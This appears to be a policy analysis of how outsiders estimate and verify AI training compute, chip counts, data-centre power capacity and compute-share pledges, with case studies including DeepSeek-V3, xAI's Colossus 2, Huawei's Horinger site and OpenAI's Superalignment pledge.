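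Epoch gives each database entry one of three confidence labels, each with a 90% range around the estimate. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, and covers figures that developers report and hardware estimates where utilisation is the only unknown. "Likely" means within a factor of 10. One example is MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on a single V100, whose developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised cores. Those two unknowns could change the total fourfold. "Speculative" means within a factor of 31, and is for estimates that depend almost entirely on plausible guesses.

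Epoch's example of a speculative entry is OpenAI's GPT-4, for which the hardware and training duration come from second-hand reports. The central estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A factor of 31 either way gives a range from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, from far below the EU threshold to well above the American one. The uncertainty about compute alone may be smaller, because the speculative label reflects the least certain of the compute, parameter count and data set size.

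Even the narrowest of these ranges is much wider than the 30% margin that the European Commission allows providers. An outside estimate can show that a company's reported figure is wrong by a factor of ten, but not that the company reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total was 1.1 × 10^25.

### How many figures come from the developer

Epoch also lists 33 models that it believes were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, in a review that runs to mid-2025. To find them, it checked new releases from companies with enough hardware, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large open models. Each entry has notes on where its figure came from.

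| Basis for the figure | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reported the total | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Number of parameters and amount of training data | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
| Hardware and training time | 3 | GPT-4, Grok-2, Grok-3 |
| Cost | 2 | Mistral Large, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Benchmark scores, alone or with hardware details | 9 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Scaling from another model's estimate | 3 | Claude Opus 4, Inflection-2.5 |
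| No figure, only a judgement that the model exceeded 10^25 | 8 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 |

Inflection-2, from 2023, is the only model with a directly reported total for training compute. Epoch thought another 22 models were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP but couldn't rule out more. The search started from public releases, so it would have missed any model that a company kept for internal use.

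Some entries, such as the one for Inflection-2.5, involve a lot of judgement. Its developers said that they had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, but OpenAI had never published that total. Taking 40% of Epoch's own estimate for GPT-4 gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch instead recorded 1.0 × 10^25, because the model scored better than Inflection-2 and staff assumed that it had used at least as much compute.

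Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch's data, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. It notes that comparisons of American and Chinese training compute in recent years are uncertain because American developers have not reported theirs directly. Several of the most resource-intensive models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were also released without parameter counts, data-set sizes or training times, the inputs for both counting methods. Stanford HAI separately describes the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about training compute, a finding of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on disclosure.

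According to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate its training compute and that most of that year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. It didn't give a total for each model.

Disclosure is also patchy for smaller and more open models. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the chips used to train the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They took the list in early May 2026 and analysed 3,876 models. A program searched each model's summary page, research paper and code repository, where these existed, for evidence of the chip maker. Strong evidence, such as a mention of Nvidia's CUDA software, could be enough to identify the maker. A language model judged weaker evidence.

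The program found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 models, about 41%. It found no sign of any chip for at least 40%. Ríos and colleagues add that Epoch lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed models in its database of notable models, and Epoch inferred some of those entries.

The true rate of disclosure is probably lower than the Hugging Face figures suggest. A page can mention CUDA because the finished model runs on Nvidia chips, whatever hardware its developer trained it on. The program also missed some disclosures, since it didn't track some chip makers, such as Cerebras, and some Chinese developers name their hardware only in Chinese-language announcements. Knowing the type of chip gives outsiders only its peak speed, which is one of the four inputs to the hardware method.

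### Checking DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published nearly all of these inputs for its V3 model. DeepSeek (2024) reported 2.788 million hours on H800 chips: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer passages, and 5,000 for the tuning that followed. It pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 chips. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives the widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million.

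An outsider can check the arithmetic in a few lines:

2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5.576 million

2,664,000 hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,301 hours, or 54 days

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At the H800's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the pre-training hours, so they averaged about 35% of their peak, which is an ordinary rate. However, DeepSeek did much of its training in an 8-bit format, in which the chip's peak is twice as high, and the rate against that peak is about 17%. Epoch AI got 23% by assuming a slower version of the H800, which plugs into a standard server slot and peaks at about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit.

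A rate of 17% or 23% is low, but it can be explained by how mixture-of-experts models work. The experts that process a token usually sit on different chips, so the chips spend a lot of time exchanging data. Epoch calculated that if all this data had gone over the cluster's slower network, one part of the exchange would have taken more than 11 days, and the whole exchange could have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek's engineers avoided most of the delay by letting the chips calculate while data was in transit and by placing experts that are often used together close to each other. Epoch concluded that DeepSeek's reported costs were, if anything, high for a model of this design, and found no evidence of underreporting.

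*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to reach a similar total, 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. This is weaker support than it looks, because the paper estimated the amount of training text with a rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, and the result depends on which parameters are counted. The paper counted all 671 billion and got 13.4 trillion tokens. Counting only the 37 billion active parameters would have given 0.74 trillion, a twentieth of what DeepSeek reported.

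The figures in DeepSeek's report also depend on one another. DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. DeepSeek probably calculated the total this way, from a typical rate, rather than by adding up logged hours. If so, the total may leave out time when the cluster stood idle, although DeepSeek reported that the run was stable and never had to return to an earlier saved version.

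A developer could also understate the figures without making them inconsistent, because they scale together. Suppose DeepSeek had trained on 29.6 trillion tokens for 108 days and then halved both figures in its report. The calculated utilisation would still be 35%, and the rate per trillion tokens would also be unchanged. Outsiders can verify the model's size because DeepSeek published its weights. Epoch calculated from the model's configuration file that the experts hold 653 billion parameters. The weights don't record how much text the model was trained on, at least not in a form that anyone has used for this check.

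Regulators might catch a large understatement by looking for models that perform better than their declared compute would predict, as Erben and colleagues suggest. Some people doubted DeepSeek's total for V3 because the model clearly outperformed Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took about twice the compute. Epoch attributed the difference to V3's better design and possibly to better data. The benchmark method had also put V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, at 4.6 times its known compute. A regulator who used this test alone would have suspected an efficient developer of understating its compute.

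The chip-hours are more useful than any of these comparisons for judging whether V3 exceeded the EU threshold. Even if every chip had run at its full 16-bit speed for all 2.788 million hours, the total would have been 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold of 10^25. In 8-bit, the chips would have had to average more than half their peak speed to exceed it. V3 was therefore almost certainly below the threshold if DeepSeek reported its hours honestly and counted all the work that the rules cover.

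### The argument over DeepSeek's chips

The $5.6 million figure became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many commentators treated the figure as the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek's report says it covers only V3's official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the wider cost far higher. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 of the more tightly restricted H100s. They estimated server spending at about $1.6 billion, and noted that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared the chips for trading, research and serving users as well as training.

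These claims are compatible with the training report. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, the V3 run would have used about 4% of them for two months, and well under 1% of what they could supply in a year. Other companies also use most of their research compute for work other than final runs. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024. Over periods that ended in 2025, the share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The totals for those two came from their stock-market listing documents, a rare source of such figures. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its $5.6 million run would imply research compute spending of roughly $25 million to $58 million. This is only a rough estimate because DeepSeek trained other models too.

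DeepSeek later reported in a *Nature* paper that training R1 cost $294,000 on 512 H800 chips, not counting V3, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Epoch had estimated about $1 million, which was 3.4 times too high if DeepSeek's number is right. Epoch had warned that it was guessing how many questions and answers DeepSeek used in each training step, and that this guess alone could have doubled the result. DeepSeek also acknowledged in the paper that it had used older A100 chips to prepare a smaller prototype, after American officials had suspected it of holding H100s without authorisation. Nvidia said it had delivered the H800s before US export restrictions took effect.

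In December 2025 the news site The Information cited six people who said DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of Blackwell chips, which succeeded Hopper and which the United States bars from export to China. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, dealers allegedly had the servers installed legally in Southeast Asia, then dismantled them and took them through customs under false pretences. Nvidia said it had no evidence of this. DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training on H800s and Huawei chips, according to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025). In February 2026 a senior American official repeated the allegation but declined to say how the government got its information, according to Deccan Herald's *China’s DeepSeek Trains AI on Nvidia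 Blackwell Chip Despite US Export Ban*.

Better evidence came in November 2026 from an analysis of published model weights. Before training starts, software fills a new model with random values that depend partly on the chip generating them. Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group, recovered traces of these values from the weights and searched for the hardware settings that would reproduce them. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that the group first tried the method on 24 models whose developers had named their chips, and that it gave the right answer every time. V3 matched the Hopper generation, as DeepSeek had said. Two versions of its successor, V4, matched Blackwell, which is hard to reconcile with the denial that PhoneArena reported.

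This shows which generation of chip DeepSeek used for V3 but not the exact model, because H800s, H200s and one common version of the H100 leave the same traces. It therefore can't show whether DeepSeek used any of the H100s that officials suspected it of holding. The traces also don't show that V4's developers trained it entirely on Nvidia chips or broke export law. Mahadik points out in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that some Chinese firms use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to sell Blackwells.

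It is still unsettled how many chips DeepSeek owned in total. The 50,000 figure is SemiAnalysis's estimate, and traces in a model's weights can't confirm it because they can be used to identify the type of chip but not how many DeepSeek owned or how long it ran them.

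## How accurate are figures for chips, power and data-centre capacity?

Outside estimates of a large AI data centre's power capacity are usually right to within a factor of 1.4 once the site is running. Company announcements can be much further off, mostly because they give a different quantity from the one readers assume, such as planned capacity instead of current capacity, or power for the whole campus instead of just the chips. Regulators care about capacity because it limits how much training a company can do, and American rules have twice used it as a threshold.

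### What a capacity figure refers to

Planned capacity is what a company intends to build. Contracted capacity is what it has agreed with a power supplier, a landlord or a customer. Energised capacity is the power the site's grid connections and generators can deliver, and operating capacity is what the finished and equipped buildings can use today.

The ranking of sites depends on whether it uses planned or operating capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin first by planned capacity, at 2,263 megawatts (MW) in 2028. The New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic had the largest operating capacity in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW, and Fairwater was not in the top three. Plans and contracts can also be paused or cancelled. Microsoft paused work on Fairwater's second phase in January 2025. ChinaTalk,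 a newsletter on China and technology, reports that Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November 2026.

A data centre may also receive less power than it has requested. xAI opened its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis in September 2024. According to a May 2025 utility document cited by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had requested another 150 MW. A capacity figure that included the requested power would have been 300 MW, twice what the grid was delivering.

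Power figures also differ in how much equipment they cover. Epoch AI estimates that, at peak load, a server in recent Nvidia systems needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips. IT power, which covers all the computing equipment, is 1.14 times the power of the servers. The whole site, including cooling and electrical losses, needs about 1.4 times the IT power, so its peak demand is about 2.44 times that of its chips. These figures describe capacity, and a site may draw less on any given day.

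Companies can count chips when they buy them, install them or start using them. Epoch AI generally assumes that a chip starts operating about three months after it is sold. It also calculated that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. This is an upper limit on the power needed for the chips in operation, because some of those sold were still in transit or in unfinished buildings.

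### Converting one gigawatt into chips

If a company announces a one-gigawatt data centre, the number of chips a regulator can infer depends on the chip generation and on what the one-gigawatt figure includes.

Nvidia lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for its DGX H100 server, which holds eight chips, or about 1.28 kW per chip. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for other computing equipment gives 1.45 kW, and multiplying by 1.4 for the whole site gives 2.03 kW.

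The best public figures for the newer Blackwell generation come from SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). SpaceX listed about 110,000 processors using about 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. That is 1.91 kW per chip, rising to 2.18 kW when other computing equipment is included and 3.05 kW for the whole site.

1,000,000 kW ÷ 2.03 kW ≈ 490,000 H100s

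1,000,000 kW ÷ 3.05 kW ≈ 330,000 Blackwells

An H100-equivalent expresses a chip's speed as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates it by dividing the chip's theoretical peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A Blackwell chip is about 2.53 H100-equivalents, so 330,000 of them count as roughly 830,000 H100s.

| What the gigawatt covers | H100s | Blackwells | Blackwells as H100-equivalents |
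|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site, at 1.4 times IT power | 490,000 | 330,000 | 830,000 |
| Whole site, at 1.2 times IT power | 570,000 | 380,000 | 970,000 |
| IT power | 690,000 | 460,000 | 1.16 million |
| Servers only | 780,000 | 520,000 | 1.32 million |

The 1.2 in the second row is Epoch AI's default for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, whose buildings are more efficient. Across the table, one gigawatt can correspond to between 490,000 and 1.32 million H100-equivalents, a factor of 2.7, even without errors or exaggeration.

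OpenAI had disclosed the total power of its data centres but not its chips, so Epoch AI converted the power into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The main assumption, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, is that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia sold. If OpenAI got newer chips than the average buyer, the estimate is too low.

Chip names can also make counts ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two Blackwell chips, so a company that reports 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. The power figure can sometimes show which is meant. SpaceX must have counted its 110,000 processors as single chips. If they had been pairs, each chip would have had less than 1 kW for itself and its share of the server, which is below the chip's own rated power.

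H100-equivalents measure chips' rated speed and don't account for how well the software uses it. Epoch AI has described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, so 1,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips will probably do less training than 1,000 H100s.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, then looks for the cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The cooling units are the most useful for measuring capacity, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the site has to remove.

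From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor space and the number and size of its fans. An analyst identifies the type of unit in a high-resolution image, counts the units and fans, and calculates:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit for the building converts to about 212 MW.

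In most cases, Epoch AI has to infer a data centre's chips from its IT power. It looks at which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened, and divides the IT power by the power each chip needs. When it knows the number and type of chips, it calculates the power from them instead, which gives a more reliable power figure.

Product specifications suggest that Epoch AI's cooling estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two. In practice, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that an IT power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

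Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater for evaporative cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans and are outside the model's scope, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Permits and power records provide a check on capacity figures. Air-quality permits list backup generators, whose total output often matches a site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest sites. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives 340 MW of IT power for that site, or about 476 MW for the whole site at the default ratio. Cleanview added up the site's grid supply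 and gas turbines and got about 500 MW. The agreement is reassuring because the first estimate is based mostly on equipment that uses power and the second on equipment that supplies it.

Permits can also be misleading. xAI's original permit for Colossus 1 covered 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one way to verify future international agreements, partly because company publications alone are not enough. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so its assessment of the method is not independent.

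Coverage is a bigger limitation than accuracy. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI can also measure a site without knowing who uses it, which makes it hard to work out any one company's total.

### Colossus 2

On 17 January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2, xAI's second and larger site in Memphis, was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". He said it would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reproduces Musk's post and Epoch AI's reply two days later. Epoch AI agreed that the site was running, but said it lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter, and probably wouldn't reach a gigawatt until May. ITC.ua puts the site's cooling capacity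 at the time at 350 MW.

Epoch AI's later timeline for the site combines satellite and drone images with SpaceX's filing. The table also gives a figure for the whole site, calculated using the default ratio of 1.4.

| Date | IT power | Whole site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 239 MW | About 335 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | About 690 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | About 1,320 MW | 1,112,000 |
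| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | About 2,140 MW | 1,824,000 |

Musk's claim was wrong for January under any definition of capacity. The site was then running at about a third of a gigawatt, even with cooling and losses included. Power for the whole site passed one gigawatt between April and June, which fits Epoch AI's prediction of May, but IT power was still slightly below a gigawatt in November. Musk's figure makes more sense as planned capacity.

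SpaceX's own filing supports the lower figure. It lists a first cluster of about 110,000 chips and 210 MW, which Epoch AI matches to equipment visible in October 2025, and a second cluster of the same size, which it dates to April 2026. The filing is also self-reported, but false statements in a stock-market filing can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so a company risks more there than in a social media post.

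SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers in August 2025 and estimated 200 MW of cooling. Epoch AI separately counted 121 in September and reached the same total. That is about a sixth below the 239 MW of IT power calculated from SpaceX's numbers, which is a typical error for this method.

Epoch AI did worse at forecasting completion dates. When it launched its data-centre database, it expected Colossus 2 to pass one gigawatt of total power in February 2026, but in January it moved that date to May. Images can show what a builder has installed, but they are weak evidence of when the builder will finish.

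### Huawei's Horinger site

Estimates are less certain for sites in China, where companies publish less and chip types are harder to establish. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because its buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. They used the cooling equipment on four buildings in the other two zones to estimate IT power at 286 MW.

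Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 170 MW for the same site in the same month. This is compatible with the 286 MW figure, which Epoch AI adjusted in two steps. It first multiplied 286 MW by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding development zone, to get about 216 MW. It then subtracted one of the four buildings, which was not yet operating, to get 170 MW. The 76% is an average for the whole zone, so Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier.

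To tell whether a building was operating, the analysts looked for parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers, and coloured streaks around the fans, which appear in satellite images when the blades are moving.

Cottier and Bye then estimated from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months between sale and operation, that the three operating buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100. The total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, so the top of the range is almost four times the bottom. As a plausibility check, they calculated that the site would have used about 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March.

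Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity by the central estimate and about 13% at the top of the range, so it is far smaller even allowing for the uncertainty. The estimate is much less useful for ranking Chinese sites. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

### Estimates of China's total compute

National totals depend on many such estimates and can change sharply when analysts change their models. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies got more than a third of their compute from remote access, meaning chips they rent in data centres abroad. In November, it put the share at roughly a fifth.

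ChinaTalk attributes the lower figure to a new model of Chinese compute. Chinese companies had not stopped using foreign chips in the meantime. By ChinaTalk's count, capacity at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, that probably have Chinese tenants grew by about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October. The revision therefore reflects a different estimate of rented capacity, the national total, or both.

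The rented share of national compute depends heavily on the estimated total. ChinaTalk estimates rented compute at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which would be a third of a national total of 3.6 million but a fifth of a total of 6 million. An analyst who found more domestic chips would therefore report a lower rented share even if the number of rented chips were the same.

The November article also gives a second share, estimating that rented chips make up about a third of the compute that China can use to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as able to do this. Many domestic chips sit in smaller clusters, so leaving those out raises the rented share. Comparing this figure with April's "more than a third" would wrongly suggest that almost nothing had changed. ChinaTalk asks readers to treat the numbers as "illustrative, not gospel".

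Comparisons with the United States also vary. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American AI companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. These ratios don't contradict each other because they compare two data-centre sites, two groups of companies and two manufacturers. None measures the overall gap between the countries.

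### Capacity as a legal trigger

President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters with internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Ansari describes this as a duty on cloud companies, which is narrower than the order's wording.

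The order did not say which number format to use. Commentators often equate the threshold with about 100,000 H100s, which is correct in 16-bit arithmetic. In the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI uses, an H100 is twice as fast, so about 50,500 would reach the threshold.

If the order had applied in China, Horinger would have been a borderline case. Its chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is above the reporting threshold, and roughly half that in 16-bit, which is below it. The result would also have depended on how the buildings were networked. Epoch AI estimates that no single building holds more than about 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 8 × 10^19 operations per second in 8-bit. If each building had its own network, the site would have had three clusters and none would have needed reporting.

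The second rule, on rented chips, is much stricter. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to ChinaTalk, a supplier needs a licence to provide chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Companies that already supply such data centres have 90 days to get one.

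The information comes from suppliers, who apply for the licences, and from data-centre operators. The rule treats a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation. It also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments every month.

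The threshold depends on who uses the chips as well as how many there are. The rule counts firms whose ultimate parent company is Chinese and intermediaries that knowingly serve them, so a supplier has to check who owns its customers and sometimes who owns their customers. It exempts compute that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. If ByteDance says it uses its chips only to rank videos, an official can't confirm that from the number of chips or the electricity bill.

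Satellite images are little help in finding clusters this small. By the conversion above, 100,000 H100s need about 145 MW of IT power, enough to stand out in the images, but 760 need only about 1.1 MW. A cluster of 760 would fit in a small part of an ordinary data centre and is far below the 100 MW at which Epoch AI generally starts tracking a site. Unless the chips can report their location and users, officials will have to rely on suppliers' sales records and data-centre operators' customer lists.

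## What does a stated share of a company's compute mean, and can it be checked?

A share of compute depends on a total, a period and a rule about which work counts, and companies rarely publish any of these. Outsiders can estimate the total from a site's power and cooling, but they can't see what the chips are running, so checking a share requires looking at the company's own records.

### OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team

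In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years.

That wording bases the share on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount doesn't grow with the company. But "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The promise could also mean a fifth of the 2023 total in each of the four years, or one year's use of that fifth spread over all four, which is 5% of the 2023 total a year.

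Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI's fleet tripled every year. The team's share of the whole fleet would then shrink quickly on either reading.

| Year | Size of fleet (2023 = 1) | A fifth of the 2023 fleet every year | The same fifth spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 3 | 7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 9 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 2026 | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Over the four years, the team would get 2% of OpenAI's total compute on the more generous reading and 0.5% on the other. Many people probably took the pledge to mean a fifth of the compute OpenAI actually has each year, which would be ten times the more generous figure.

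OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, resigned and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that he agreed the company had "a lot more to do". Days later Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

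The sources were anonymous, but their account fits what Leike said under his own name. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promise, because a team that received 5% in its first year would have received far too little under one reading of the promise and exactly the right amount under the other. OpenAI had published neither the size of its 2023 fleet nor the chip-hours the team used, so outsiders couldn't calculate the team's share.

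### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic has since published a split of its own compute, in dollars, in its stock-market filing. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to the filing as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers.

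A company's research can take up a different share of its compute costs than of its compute. If a company used half its chip-hours for research on chips that cost $3 an hour, and the other half for customers on equally fast chips at $1.50, research would account for half the compute but two-thirds of the cost. A split between research and customers also doesn't show how much of the research was about safety, which is the share OpenAI's pledge concerned.

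### A full set of compute accounts

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for measuring such shares. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen work with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants to slow it. The group uses "pacing" to mean delaying when companies develop AI of a given ability. Under the proposal, companies would regularly report how they divide their compute, and outside auditors would check the reports. Companies would then move compute from capabilities research (work that makes AI more capable) to customers and safety.

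Each company would start by logging the GPU-hours, chip type and time of every job that runs on its chips. The other details depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and data sets, any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's account key, model, number of tokens, and whether the text later feeds into training |
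| Internal use of models | Account key, model, number of tokens, whether the text feeds into training, and any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, and the jobs under watch |

The log would also include transcripts, except for customers whose contracts forbid the company from storing their text. An auditor would have to judge the work for those customers without reading it.

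These details let an auditor compare one entry with another. In Dean and Larsen's sample log, a customer's job of 41 million tokens corresponds to a misuse-detection job that also covers 41 million tokens. If a company's monitors had processed only half the customer traffic it claimed, an auditor would have reason to ask what the rest was.

The company would then convert all the hours into one unit, such as the H100-equivalent, which can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a company serves customers with 100,000 H100s and runs its research on 50,000 Blackwells, with every chip busy all the time. Research takes a third of the raw GPU-hours, but 56% of the total if each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100s, the rate Epoch AI uses. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their conversion ratios, presumably for this reason. Their sample log also lists "GB200", a name that covers two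 Blackwells, as a type of chip, so companies would have to state whether an hour on one counts as one GPU-hour or two.

Chip-hours don't measure how fully the chips are used, so a company with a cap on its research chip-hours could still get more research done by improving its software.

Next, the company would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, partly with an AI classifier and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and any internal use of AI that supports this work.

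### Idle compute

The company would also estimate its idle compute, meaning chips that are switched off or not in use. Dean and Larsen include downtime, new racks that haven't started work, and spares kept ready for breakdowns. A chip waiting for data in the middle of a job presumably counts as busy.

Idle chips count toward a company's total compute, so they raise the share of working chips that a percentage cap allows it to use. If 7% of a company's compute is idle, a 15% cap on capabilities research lets it use 16% of its working chips. At 30% idle, the same cap allows 21%. A fast-growing company could have about a quarter of its chips idle at any time without intending to. This would happen if its fleet tripled in a year and new chips took three months to start running, the lag that Epoch AI generally assumes. A cap on a share of compute would therefore need to specify whether chips enter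 the total when the company receives them or when they start running.

It is also hard to prove that a chip was idle. A job log can only show that nobody recorded a job on the chip. An auditor would want independent evidence, such as electricity readings for the racks.

### The example breakdown

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one for a company that is not pacing and one for a company that is.

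| Use | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the text later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Their totals imply the 1% for paced customer text that feeds into training. They describe the 2% as part of the 19%, but the column adds up to 100% only if the 2% is separate. Their headline figure of 66% for capabilities work also includes the 2%. A defensible figure for the share of compute this imaginary company uses for capabilities could therefore be 64% without the 2%, 66% with it, or 71% if idle chips are left out of the total.

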